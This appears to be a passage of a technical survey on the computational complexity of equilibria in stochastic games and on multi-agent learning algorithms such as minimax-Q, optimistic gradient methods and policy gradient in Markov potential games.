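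The copying gadget fails if players' strategies can depend on the time step. Suppose $x$ stays at 0.3 and the game has a fixed last step. Player 2's choice at each step depends on $y$ one step later, which depends on player 2's choice one step after that. Counted backward from the last step, the values of $y$ are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. These strategies form an equilibrium, and backward induction finds them in a single pass, but $y$ never equals 0.3. Stationarity makes the problem hard because the same $y$ must be a best reply to choices that depend on $y$.

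### How small the error has to be

Hansen and Nie prove that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, finding a two-player stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any error below $(3 - 2\sqrt2)/288$, or about 0.0006. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover an error of 1%.

The constants are so small partly because players in an approximate equilibrium may still put a little probability on bad actions, which would disrupt the gadgets. Daskalakis and colleagues remove those actions, but this turns an error of $\varepsilon$ into one of up to $6\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)}$. At $\gamma = 1/2$, keeping the resulting error below 0.01 requires $\varepsilon$ below about $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$.

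### Exact equilibria with two, three and four players

Hansen and Nie also prove that finding an exact stationary equilibrium is in PPAD, and hence PPAD-complete, for two players taking turns. It follows that every such game with rational data has a rational stationary equilibrium. Lemke's algorithm, which moves between corner points much as the simplex method does, can in principle compute one. Rationality need not hold when players move simultaneously, even in zero-sum games, since hide-or-run has an irrational solution.

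With three players, turn-based games too can lack a rational stationary equilibrium. Hansen and Nie construct such games with rational data whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational, so computing an equilibrium exactly can't be in PPAD, where every problem's solutions are finite strings of bits. With four players, they prove that exact computation is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, the problem of comparing a sum of square roots of integers with a given integer. The sum and the integer can agree to a great many digits, and no polynomial-time algorithm for comparing them was known when Hansen and Nie wrote.

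Earlier work by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues placed the problem of computing an exact equilibrium in FIXP, a class defined by exact fixed points of arithmetic circuits. This gives an upper bound, but these results don't determine the problem's precise complexity for three or more players. Computing an approximate equilibrium remains in PPAD for any number of players, under Jin and colleagues' conditions.

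### Errors measured from the starting state

The constant-error theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues uses a definition of equilibrium in which no player can gain more than the allowed error by changing strategy, whatever state the game starts from. An online learner can't meet this requirement at states that play never reaches. A more realistic requirement limits only a player's average gain over the game's starting distribution.

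They prove that this version is also PPAD-hard, but only for an error of $c/S$, where $c$ is a constant and $S$ is the number of states. If a game starts in one of 1,000 states with equal probability, a gain of 1 at a single state adds only 0.001 to the average gain, yet the circuit gate at that state could fail completely. An error of $c/S$ rules this out, but a constant error lets a small fraction of the gates fail.

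Proving hardness at a constant error requires circuits that are hard to satisfy even when some gates may fail. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in 2015 that such circuits exist, meaning that for some constants $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a fraction $\delta$ of the gates to within $\varepsilon$. They named the conjecture "PCP for PPAD" after a similar theorem about NP. OpenAI proved it in October 2026, and the paper is listed as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's list of that month's results.

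With two players and $\gamma = 1/2$, finding a stationary Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard at a constant error, even when one measures gains only from the starting distribution. Some papers from the same month still state theorems that are conditional on the conjecture, including *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) and *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026).

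Solving a generalized circuit is hard only when the allowed error and the fraction of gates that may fail are both small. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, prove that the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm at any constant error if more than a fifth of the gates may fail. If every gate must hold, the problem is PPAD-complete for constant errors below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for constant errors of 1/6 or more.

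### Bounds that rest on exponential-time hypotheses

PPAD-hardness doesn't determine how much time a problem needs, and finer lower bounds require stronger assumptions. A common one is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each can be satisfied.

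The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. Both have proofs checked in Lean. Lower bounds that assumed ETH are therefore no longer supported. One example is a 2015 result by Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, which showed that if ETH holds, finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff in a one-shot game of size $n$ takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ time. The PPAD-hardness results above did not assume ETH, so they are unaffected.

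ETH for PPAD is a separate hypothesis that solving the end-of-the-line problem takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(m)}$, where $m$ is the size of the circuits. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than $m$ by a factor of some power of $\log m$. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) shows that this hypothesis and PCP for PPAD together imply a similar bound for finding approximate equilibria of a network game with $m$ players on each side, where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. The bound holds even if a small fraction of players may gain by deviating.

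OpenAI's PCP theorem removes one of those two assumptions. Its quasilinear form matters because it enlarges the problem only by logarithmic factors, whereas a reduction that squared the size would weaken the bound to roughly $2^{\sqrt m}$.

Refuting ETH would not by itself refute the PPAD version. A 3-SAT formula with on the order of $m$ variables can express that a vertex solves the end-of-the-line problem, so a $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm for 3-SAT also solves that problem in time $2^{o(m)}$. This would refute a PPAD version that required an exponent proportional to $m$. But the tilde in the PPAD version hides powers of $\log m$, so that version fails only if an algorithm reduces the exponent by more than every power of $\log m$, which a bound of $2^{o(n)}$ doesn't guarantee.

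The new algorithms make no practical difference to solving games. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

### Versions that are easier

Dropping stationarity helps in all cases except Nash equilibrium with simultaneous moves, where every stage game can itself be hard. For approximate equilibria with $1/(1-\gamma)$ at most polynomial in the size of the game, the results are:

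| Equilibrium | Turn-based | Simultaneous moves |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary Nash | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Stationary coarse correlated | PPAD-complete | PPAD-hard |
| Time-dependent Nash | polynomial | PPAD-complete |
| Time-dependent coarse correlated | polynomial | polynomial |

The polynomial-time results come from backward induction. In a turn-based game, the player to move picks the best action at each stage. With simultaneous moves, a linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of each stage game. The same method works for games with a fixed last step, and learning algorithms can find time-dependent coarse correlated equilibria without being given a model of the game.

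The drawback is that players need a shared clock and a separate rule for each step. If payoffs multiplied by $1-\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1, keeping the error to 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$ requires about 460 rules.

Players who need stationary strategies have to rely on special structure. Zero-sum games are easier because each state has a single value, and potential games are easier because one function tracks every player's gain from deviating. Jin and colleagues add two kinds of turn-based game in which an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. In the first, the number of states is fixed. In the second, each player receives rewards at only one state, which that player controls, and all the rewards have the same sign. Games of the second kind always have a pure stationary equilibrium, and players can find one approximately by repeatedly switching to better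 replies.

Finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when players cannot affect each other's states. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, studies games with long-run average payoffs in which each player has a private state that only that player's actions affect. The problem remains hard because rewards may still depend on everyone's states and actions, so these games include all one-shot games. Etesami's learning algorithm guarantees only that the record of play over time forms an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Convergence to an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium requires a further stability condition on the rewards.

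## Learning a zero-sum game from play

The hardness results for general-sum games don't apply to two-player zero-sum games, where every state has a single value for a learner to estimate. How well a learner does depends largely on whether it can observe the opponent's actions. Value iteration works almost unchanged when it can, but otherwise simple learning rules may circle the equilibrium forever. The methods that prevent this all work only under certain conditions.

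### Minimax-Q

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities in order to average over possible next states. A learner can instead use whichever state actually came next, and let many small updates do the averaging. In 1994, Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called minimax-Q. Suppose the learner chooses $a$ in state $s$, sees the opponent choose $b$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$. It then updates

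$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma V(s')\right), \qquad V(s') = \max_x \min_{b'} \sum_{a'} x_{a'}\, Q(s',a',b'),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $x$ is a mix of the learner's actions. The entries $Q(s,\cdot,\cdot)$ are the learner's estimate of the stage game at $s$, and a linear program gives that game's value.

In hide-or-run with $\gamma = 1/2$, only the players' choices are random, so the runner can use $\alpha = 1$. Once the runner has seen the three pairs of actions that end the game, only the entry for hiding and waiting is still wrong. If that entry starts at 0, the stage game is worth 1/2. The next time the players hide and wait, the entry becomes 1/4 and the value 4/7, and the time after that they become 2/7 and 7/12. Value iteration produces the same values. When rewards or transitions are random, $\alpha$ has to shrink so that the estimates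 settle.

Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, prove that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the following conditions hold:

- The observed transitions follow the game's true probabilities, and the observed rewards have the right mean and finite variance.
- The learner updates every pair of actions in every state infinitely often.
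- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. A step size of $1/n$ at the $n$-th update meets this condition.

The proof uses the same contraction as value iteration. It shows that noisy updates to one entry at a time converge whenever the corresponding noiseless update of all entries converges.

The second condition partly depends on the opponent. If the thrower always throws, the runner never sees what happens when both players stay put. Littman later acknowledged this weakness in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* and preferred the guarantees of R-Max, a 2002 algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz. R-Max estimates a model of the game and assigns the highest possible reward to states it has rarely visited, which draws the learner towards them. It plays nearly optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps. The theorem for minimax-Q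 gives no bound on how long learning takes.

### The soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on a small soccer game. Two players occupy different squares of a four-by-five grid, and one has the ball. Each chooses to stand still or move one square, and the two moves happen in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays in place, and the ball goes to the other player. Carrying the ball into the correct goal scores a point and resets the board. An attacker who always does the same thing in the same position can be blocked forever, so good play requires some randomness.

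Littman trained four strategies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's actions and backs up the highest action value. One learner of each kind trained against an opponent that moved at random, and the other against a copy of itself that was also learning. Littman then froze the strategies and tested them against a random player, against a simple hand-written strategy, and against a challenger trained by Q-learning specifically to beat them. They won the following shares of completed games:

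| Training | Random player | Hand-written strategy | Trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q against random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q against itself | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning against random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning against itself | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The Q-learning strategy that did best against both fixed opponents never scored against its challenger. It did well against the hand-written strategy because its defence happened to suit that opponent perfectly. It failed against the challenger because Q-learning looks for deterministic strategies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Likewise, a runner in hide-or-run who always hides or always runs can guarantee nothing.

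An optimal strategy would have won at least half of its decided games against any challenger, so minimax-Q had not converged either. The game has 760 arrangements of players and ball and 25 pairs of actions, which makes 19,000 entries to learn. A million steps update each entry about 53 times on average. Littman also multiplied the step size by 0.9999954 after every step, so the step sizes would add up to about 217,000 however long training continued. The later convergence theorem requires an infinite sum, so it does not cover this schedule. The strategies may have been more exploitable than the challengers' results show, because a challenger trained for a million steps may not have found the best response.

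Critics of the experiment asked why the learners should stop learning before the test. A player that keeps adapting might not need to randomise, since it could change its behaviour whenever an opponent began to exploit it. Littman had already answered in his 1994 paper that an opponent could mislead such a player into learning a poor strategy and then exploit it.

### Why independent learners face a moving target

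Minimax-Q stores a separate value for each pair of its own and its opponent's actions, so its estimates stay valid when the opponent's strategy changes. An independent learner doesn't observe the opponent's actions, so it can store only one value for each of its own actions. In hide-or-run, running is worth 0.9 to the runner if the thrower throws 10% of the time and 0.1 if the thrower throws 90% of the time. An estimate averaged over past rounds may therefore reflect a strategy the thrower no longer uses.

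States add a second source of change. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* that results about repeated one-shot games don't carry over, because the stage games change as the players' future behaviour changes. If the thrower throws with probability $q$, hiding is worth $q + (1-q)\gamma v$ to the runner, where $v$ is the value of remaining behind the bush. Both $q$ and $v$ change while the players learn.

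According to *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021), Condon showed in 1990 that players in turn-based games can cycle even if they know their exact action values against the current opponent. This can happen if both use policy iteration independently or if both switch to best responses. They converge if one player uses policy iteration and the other always plays a best response, as in the Hoffman–Karp method.

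### Circling in matching pennies

Matching pennies has no states to complicate matters, yet simultaneous learning fails there too. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. Player 1's expected payoff is $4xy$, and the equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, the update is

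$$x \leftarrow x + 4\eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 4\eta x,$$

and the new squared distance from equilibrium is

$$(x + 4\eta y)^2 + (y - 4\eta x)^2 = (1 + 16\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

Every step therefore moves the players further from the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps they would circle it at a constant distance, but with $\eta = 0.05$ the distance grows by about 2% per step. One full circuit takes about 32 steps and leaves them 87% further away. Eventually their probabilities reach 0 or 1, and after that the players cycle near the edge of the range.

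The average of their strategies does much better. A standard regret bound for gradient steps shows that after $T$ steps, the exploitability of the two average strategies is at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + 4\eta.$$

With $\eta = 0.0005$ and a million steps, this is 0.004, although the strategies being played may still be far from equilibrium. The argument relies on each player's payoff being linear in that player's probabilities, which isn't true in a stochastic game, so averaging the probabilities no longer carries this guarantee. The players still circle the equilibrium, however. In hide-or-run, every mix of hiding and running gives the same payoff against an equilibrium opponent, so near the equilibrium the gradients only push the players around it, as in matching pennies.

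### Unequal step sizes

One remedy is to let one player learn much more slowly than the other. Suppose player 1 is the slow learner in matching pennies, so that player 2 is always close to a best response. If player 1 plays heads more than half the time, player 2 plays tails, and player 1 gradually plays heads less often. If player 1 plays heads less than half the time, player 2 switches to heads, and player 1 gradually plays heads more often. Player 1's probability of heads settles close to 1/2, while player 2 keeps switching between heads and tails.

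Daskalakis and colleagues prove that this works in zero-sum stochastic games that stop with probability at least $\zeta > 0$ at every step. In each episode, a player observes only the states, its own actions and the rewards. It then adjusts its probabilities with a gradient estimated from that episode alone, and always keeps some random exploration. Let the slow player be the minimiser, with strategy $\pi_1^{(i)}$ in episode $i$, and let $V^*$ be the value of the game. After $N$ episodes,

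$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\pi_2} V(\pi_1^{(i)}, \pi_2)\right] - V^* \le \varepsilon,$$

where $N$ is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\zeta$, the numbers of states and actions, and a coefficient described below.

The guarantee covers only the slow player, whose strategies are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on average over the episodes. The slow player's last strategy may not be that close to optimal, and the fast player's strategies may all be poor. To get good strategies for both sides, the players have to repeat the process with the roles swapped. The method also requires some coordination, because the players have to agree beforehand who will be slow.

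The proof works because a player facing a fixed opponent can't get stuck at a bad local optimum if episodes start often enough in the states that a best response visits. The coefficient compares how often episodes start in each state with how often play visits that state when a player best-responds. If every episode starts in the same state and play then moves to others, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

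The theorem's step sizes are proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ for the slow player and $\varepsilon^6$ for the fast player. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, leaving out constants, the slow player's steps are about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, which is about 30,000 times smaller than the fast player's. Daskalakis and colleagues expect that the rate can be improved, but the current result shows that learning is possible in polynomial time and offers little guidance on how to set up a real learner.

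### Optimism and regularisation

Optimistic gradient methods let both players use the same step size. Each player estimates where the gradient is heading by taking twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In matching pennies, player 1's update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 4\eta\,(2y_t - y_{t-1}),$$

and player 2's changes in the same way. At $\eta = 0.05$, the distance from equilibrium now shrinks by about 2% per step instead of growing by 2%. Players who start 0.1 away are about 0.012 away after 100 steps, and no averaging is necessary.

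Proving that this works is harder in games with states. Hide-or-run belongs to a class that von Neumann studied in 1945, in which the payoff is the expected reward per round divided by the chance that the game stops in that round. Daskalakis and colleagues show that the usual condition for proving last-iterate convergence fails even in some games of this class. The extragradient method, a close relative of optimism, still converged in their experiments, and they left proving that it always does as an open problem.

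Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, combine optimistic gradient updates at every state with a slowly changing estimate of that state's value. They prove that the strategies being played converge to the set of Nash equilibria, and they bound the distance from that set after a given time. Neither player needs to see the other's actions, and both follow the same rule. However, Sayin and colleagues note that without a model of the game, the players must coordinate by holding their strategies fixed for several steps at a time while they collect data.

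Regularisation stops the spiral by penalising each player for moving away from even randomising. With a penalty of $x^2/2$ for player 1 and $y^2/2$ for player 2, each gradient step of size 0.05 in matching pennies shrinks the distance to equilibrium by about 3%. The equilibrium of that game is even randomising, so the penalty does not pull the players away from it. In hide-or-run it would, so the penalty has to fade over time if they are to reach the equilibrium exactly.

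### Slower-moving value estimates

Sayin and colleagues instead separate two speeds within each player. Every player keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ for each of its own actions and an estimate $v(s)$ for each state, and uses logit choice, with probabilities proportional to $e^{q(s,a)/\tau}$, where a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choice more random. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the resulting probability of the action taken, the updates are

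$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \frac{\alpha}{\pi(a \mid s)}\left(r + \gamma v(s') - q(s,a)\right),$$

$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \beta\left(\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, q(s,a') - v(s)\right).$$

Dividing the step size by $\pi(a \mid s)$ compensates for rare actions. If a runner runs a tenth of the time, the division makes each update to the estimate for running ten times as large, up to a cap, so the estimates for all actions move at the same average rate.

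The step size $\beta$ shrinks faster than $\alpha$, so the values eventually change much more slowly than the action estimates. Each state then resembles a repeated one-shot game, in which this kind of smoothed best response converges if the game is zero-sum, and the slow updates to the values amount to value iteration. But the players' value estimates needn't be exact opposites, so the stage games they perceive may not be zero-sum at first. Much of the proof shows that these games become zero-sum in the limit.

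If the temperature falls to zero slowly enough, the value estimates converge almost surely to the true values, and a weighted average of each player's past strategies converges to an equilibrium. Both results require that play can reach every state from every other within a bounded number of steps, whatever the players do. Under the weaker condition that some sequence of actions makes each state reachable, the temperature has to stay above some $\epsilon > 0$, and the estimates end up within an error proportional to $\epsilon$ of the true values. Hide-or-run meets neither condition, because the game ends and the players would have to restart it to keep learning.

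The same rule also does well against an opponent who isn't learning. If the opponent's strategy converges to a stationary one that uses every action, the learner's average strategy converges to a best response.

These results describe only the limit, and the two speeds can take a very long time to separate. Sayin and colleagues ran simulations with $\alpha = 1/c^{0.9}$ and $\beta = 1/c$ at the $c$-th visit to a state, so $\beta$ is still a quarter of $\alpha$ after a million visits. The estimates nevertheless approached the equilibrium values in random games with five states, three actions per player and $\gamma = 0.6$.

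A more recent method uses three speeds. In *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) store each player's strategy explicitly. Action estimates change fastest, the strategy moves more slowly towards the action that currently looks best, and state values change most slowly. Players also explore at random with probability $\epsilon$. The guarantee applies to the strategies being played, without averaging. In the limit, no player can gain more than

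$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, R$$

by deviating, where $R$ is the largest expected reward in absolute size. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a limit of 0.01 requires $\epsilon = 0.00005$. A player with two actions might then try the worse one only once in 40,000 visits to a state, so learning about it could take extremely long.

The theorem also assumes that the game can move from any state to any other in one step, whichever actions the players choose. This is much stronger than Sayin and colleagues' condition, and few games with a board or a map would meet it. In return, the same algorithm also converges when all players have identical payoffs, and a player doesn't need to know which kind of game it is in.

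### How much data learning requires

A guarantee of convergence in the limit does not specify how many observations are enough. The tightest bounds on that number are for games with a fixed number of steps and learners who can query a simulator. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ and $B$ the numbers of actions of the two players, and $H$ the number of steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, transition probabilities may differ from step to step, and the aim is to find a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone.

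The direct approach is to sample every pair of actions equally often in every state and at every step, estimate the transition probabilities, and solve the estimated game by backward induction. Chen and colleagues give the number of samples for this as roughly

$$\frac{S A B H^4}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, for any $\varepsilon$ up to $\sqrt{H}$. There are $SABH$ combinations of state, actions and step, and each needs about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

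They also prove that no method can always succeed with fewer than about

$$\frac{S \max(A,B)\, H^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. The direct approach exceeds this bound because it treats every pair of actions as a separate thing to learn. An algorithm called Q-FTRL avoids this by concentrating its samples on what matters to each player, given the strategies learned so far. Its sample count has $A + B$ in place of $AB$. Since $A + B$ is at most twice the larger of the two numbers, Q-FTRL matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms.

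For example, in a game with 100 states, ten actions per player and ten steps, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 (1% of the highest possible total) takes 10 billion samples with the direct approach and 2 billion with Q-FTRL, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound is 1 billion. With 100 actions per player, the direct approach needs 50 times as many samples as Q-FTRL. Uniform sampling is often good enough for a single agent, so the second player creates this difficulty.

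### Regret against an arbitrary opponent

Most of these guarantees assume that both players follow the prescribed algorithm, or that a simulator plays both sides. A more ambitious goal is to do well against any opponent, as measured by regret relative to the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Simple algorithms achieve low average regret in repeated one-shot games, but doing so in stochastic games can require an impossibly large amount of data.

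In one simple game, the learner presses one of two buttons in each of 30 rounds, and the opponent then chooses a reward of 1 or 0 for the learner. The opponent could give 1 only when the presses match a secret code that stays the same in every episode. The best fixed strategy against this opponent is to enter the code, which yields 1 every time. But there are $2^{30}$ possible codes, about a billion, and a wrong attempt doesn't reveal which presses were correct. If the code is random, the learner needs about half a billion episodes on average to find it, and each extra round doubles that number.

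In other games, the learner may have plenty of data but no known way to use it quickly. Bai, Jin and Yu linked this problem in 2020 to learning parity with noise, where each example is a random string of bits and an answer for whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even, though some answers are wrong. An opponent can spell out the string move by move and reward the learner for giving the right answer at the end. A moderate number of examples is enough to determine the hidden positions. A fast learner with low regret against every opponent could be used to find them efficiently, but some cryptographic schemes rely on nobody being able to do so.

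These examples don't contradict Sayin and colleagues' best-response guarantee, which requires an opponent whose choices depend only on the current state. Both opponents here also react to what happened earlier in the episode. A learner can still aim for the value of the game, the benchmark R-Max uses. In the button game that value is 0 because the opponent can always refuse to pay, so every strategy meets the benchmark, even one that never finds the code.

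## Learning when interests are shared or mixed

When players' interests overlap, learners no longer have a single value to aim for, because different equilibria can give players different payoffs. In some games, a single function measures what any player gains by changing strategy, and independent gradient steps then lead to a Nash equilibrium. In other general-sum games, players can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently, but impossibility theorems rule out many ways of learning a Nash equilibrium.

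### Markov potential games

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as a stochastic game with a function $\Phi_s(\pi)$, called the potential, such that

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s) = \Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi)$$

for every player $i$, every state $s$ and all stationary strategies. When one player changes strategy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff.

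Matching pennies has no potential. From any pair of choices, the losing player can gain 2 by switching, which makes the other player the loser. After four such switches, both players are back at their original choices. A potential would have to rise by 2 with each switch, or 8 in total, and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

Hide-or-run becomes a Markov potential game if both players receive the runner's payoff. They each earn 1 if the runner runs or the thrower throws, but not both, and their common payoff $V(p,q)$ is the potential.

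In independent policy gradient, each player takes a small step in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest, then projects the result back onto valid probabilities. In a Markov potential game, a player's payoff and the potential $\Phi$ have the same gradient with respect to that player's strategy. The players' separate steps therefore add up to one step of gradient ascent on $\Phi$, even though no player knows $\Phi$. Small enough steps never lower $\Phi$, and $\Phi$ is bounded, so the steps must eventually become tiny. With the others' strategies fixed, each player faces a Markov decision process, where gradient ascent stops only at an optimal strategy as long as play visits every state. A point where all the players stop is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

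In the friendly version of hide-or-run with $\gamma = 1/2$, whichever player starts with the higher probability of acting ends up acting for certain, and the other player stops acting. If the two probabilities start exactly equal, they stay equal and settle at 0.414, as in the zero-sum game. That point is also a Nash equilibrium of the friendly game, but it is unstable. If each player changes their probability by 0.1 times the slope of their payoff, any difference between the two probabilities grows by about 20% per step near that point.

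### Why a potential at every state is not enough

Any game in which all players receive identical rewards is a Markov potential game. A game whose immediate rewards have a potential at each state is not always one, and Leonardos and colleagues give two counterexamples.

In the first game, player A earns 2 per step in one state and player B earns 2 per step in the other, whatever they do. Each player picks 0 or 1, and play changes state if their picks differ. No action affects an immediate reward, so a constant serves as the potential at each state. But in A's state, A wants to match and B wants to differ, so they are playing matching pennies with a delayed payoff. Every Markov potential game has a pure equilibrium, because strategies that maximise $\Phi$ form an equilibrium and the players can replace their mixed strategies one at a time with pure best replies without lowering $\Phi$. This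 game has no pure equilibrium, so it is not a Markov potential game. The original hide-or-run is not one either, for the same reason.

In the second counterexample, the players have similar preferences over states. Two players would like to coordinate but favour different options. If both choose option 0, they play again, and otherwise they move to a state where they have no more choices. Let $p$ and $q$ be their probabilities of choosing option 0. Player $i$'s payoff has the form

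$$\frac{\phi(p,q) + u_i}{1 - \gamma pq},$$

where $\phi$ is common to both players and $u_i$ depends only on the other player's strategy. In a one-shot game, $u_i$ would cancel when player $i$ compared two strategies. Here player $i$'s strategy also changes the denominator, because it affects how long the players stay in the first state. Leonardos and colleagues note that the game still has an ordinal potential, which rises whenever a player's change of strategy is profitable, but not necessarily by the same amount. Gradient ascent still converges in the limit if an ordinal potential is differentiable, but they have no bound on how long it takes.

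If the players' actions don't affect the transitions, a game with a potential at every state is a Markov potential game. A Markov potential game doesn't need a potential at every state, though, and can even contain a state with zero-sum rewards. For example, if each player receives the other's reward one step later, multiplied by $1/\gamma$, both earn the same discounted total over the two steps.

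These results assume that every player sees the whole state. If players share a reward but each sees only part of the state, finding their best joint strategy is NEXP-hard (*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026), so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem.

### How long gradient ascent takes

Suppose that there are $n$ players with at most $A$ actions each, $S$ states, and rewards between −1 and 1. With steps of size $(1-\gamma)^3/(2n\gamma A)$, Leonardos and colleagues prove that the players reach strategies from which nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ within

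$$T = \frac{16\, n\, \gamma\, D^2 S A\, \Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\, \varepsilon^2}$$

steps. Here $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential, and $D$ compares how often play visits each state with how often it starts there. The theorem guarantees only that some set of strategies along the way is this good, and it need not be the last.

Zhang, Ren and Li (2022), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, prove a similar bound on the average over all steps. If a player's gap is what they could gain by deviating, the average of the largest squared gap is at most $\varepsilon^2$ after

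$$T = \frac{64\, M^2\, (\Phi_{\max} - \Phi_{\min})\, S \sum_i A_i}{(1-\gamma)^3\, \varepsilon^2}$$

steps, where $A_i$ is player $i$'s number of actions and $M$ is the largest ratio between the frequencies with which any two sets of strategies visit the same state. A randomly chosen step then has a gap of at most $1.74\varepsilon$ with probability at least 2/3. They also prove that the gap goes to zero in the limit.

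Both bounds are linear in the number of players, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially. The linear scaling assumes that the range of the potential stays fixed, as it does when players have identical rewards. If $n$ players make unrelated choices, the potential is the sum of their payoffs, so its range also grows with $n$ and the bounds become quadratic.

The constants are too large for the theorems to guide practice. Leonardos and colleagues tested the method with eight players, four locations, two states and $\gamma = 0.99$. Players earned more at crowded locations, but if more than four chose the same one, everybody's rewards dropped until they spread out again. With a common step size of 0.0001, about 6,000 times larger than the theorem allows, all ten runs reached the same pure equilibrium. Runs with a step size of 0.001 did not converge consistently. For a game of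 this size, even with $D$ and $\Phi_{\max}$ set to 1, the theorem's bound is about ten trillion steps for an error of 1, on a scale where payoffs can reach 100. The test may also fall outside the theorem, because the players' actions affect the transitions, and a potential at each state is then not enough to guarantee that the theorem applies.

When players must estimate their gradients from play, both papers' bounds on the number of samples grow like $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. In Zhang and colleagues' version, all players hold their strategies fixed for a phase of agreed length. Each player uses its own observations to estimate the decision process that the others' average behaviour creates, then takes one gradient step. Zhang and colleagues describe the total number of samples as linear in $n$, but the conditions in their theorem give a total that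 grows like $n^2$, because both the length of a phase and the number of phases grow with $n$.

### Convergence near a strict equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues also prove a local result that needs no potential. An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse, which is possible only if all the strategies are pure. With rewards between 0 and 1, gradient steps converge to a strict equilibrium if every player's action probabilities at every state start within a total distance of

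$$\frac{\Delta\,(1-\gamma)^3}{8\,n\,S \sum_i A_i}$$

from it. The number $\Delta$ measures how much worse the next-best action is, weighted by how often play visits the state. Each step of size $\eta$ reduces the distance by at least $\eta\Delta/2$, so the players reach the equilibrium exactly after finitely many steps.

The theorem may guarantee convergence only from a tiny region around the equilibrium. In the friendly version of hide-or-run, one strict equilibrium is for the runner to run and the thrower to wait. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and the finished game counted as a second state, the theorem applies only if each player initially chooses the wrong action with probability at most 0.00024. But gradient ascent with small steps reaches this equilibrium whenever the runner is initially more likely to run than the thrower is to throw. The theorem gives no guarantee for games without a pure equilibrium,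 such as the original hide-or-run and the ball game.

### V-learning

Most general-sum games have no potential. Nash-Q doesn't require one, but it stores a value for every joint action, and ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions at every state. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this table for games that last $H$ steps. For each state and step, a player stores only a value, a visit count and probabilities for their own ten actions.

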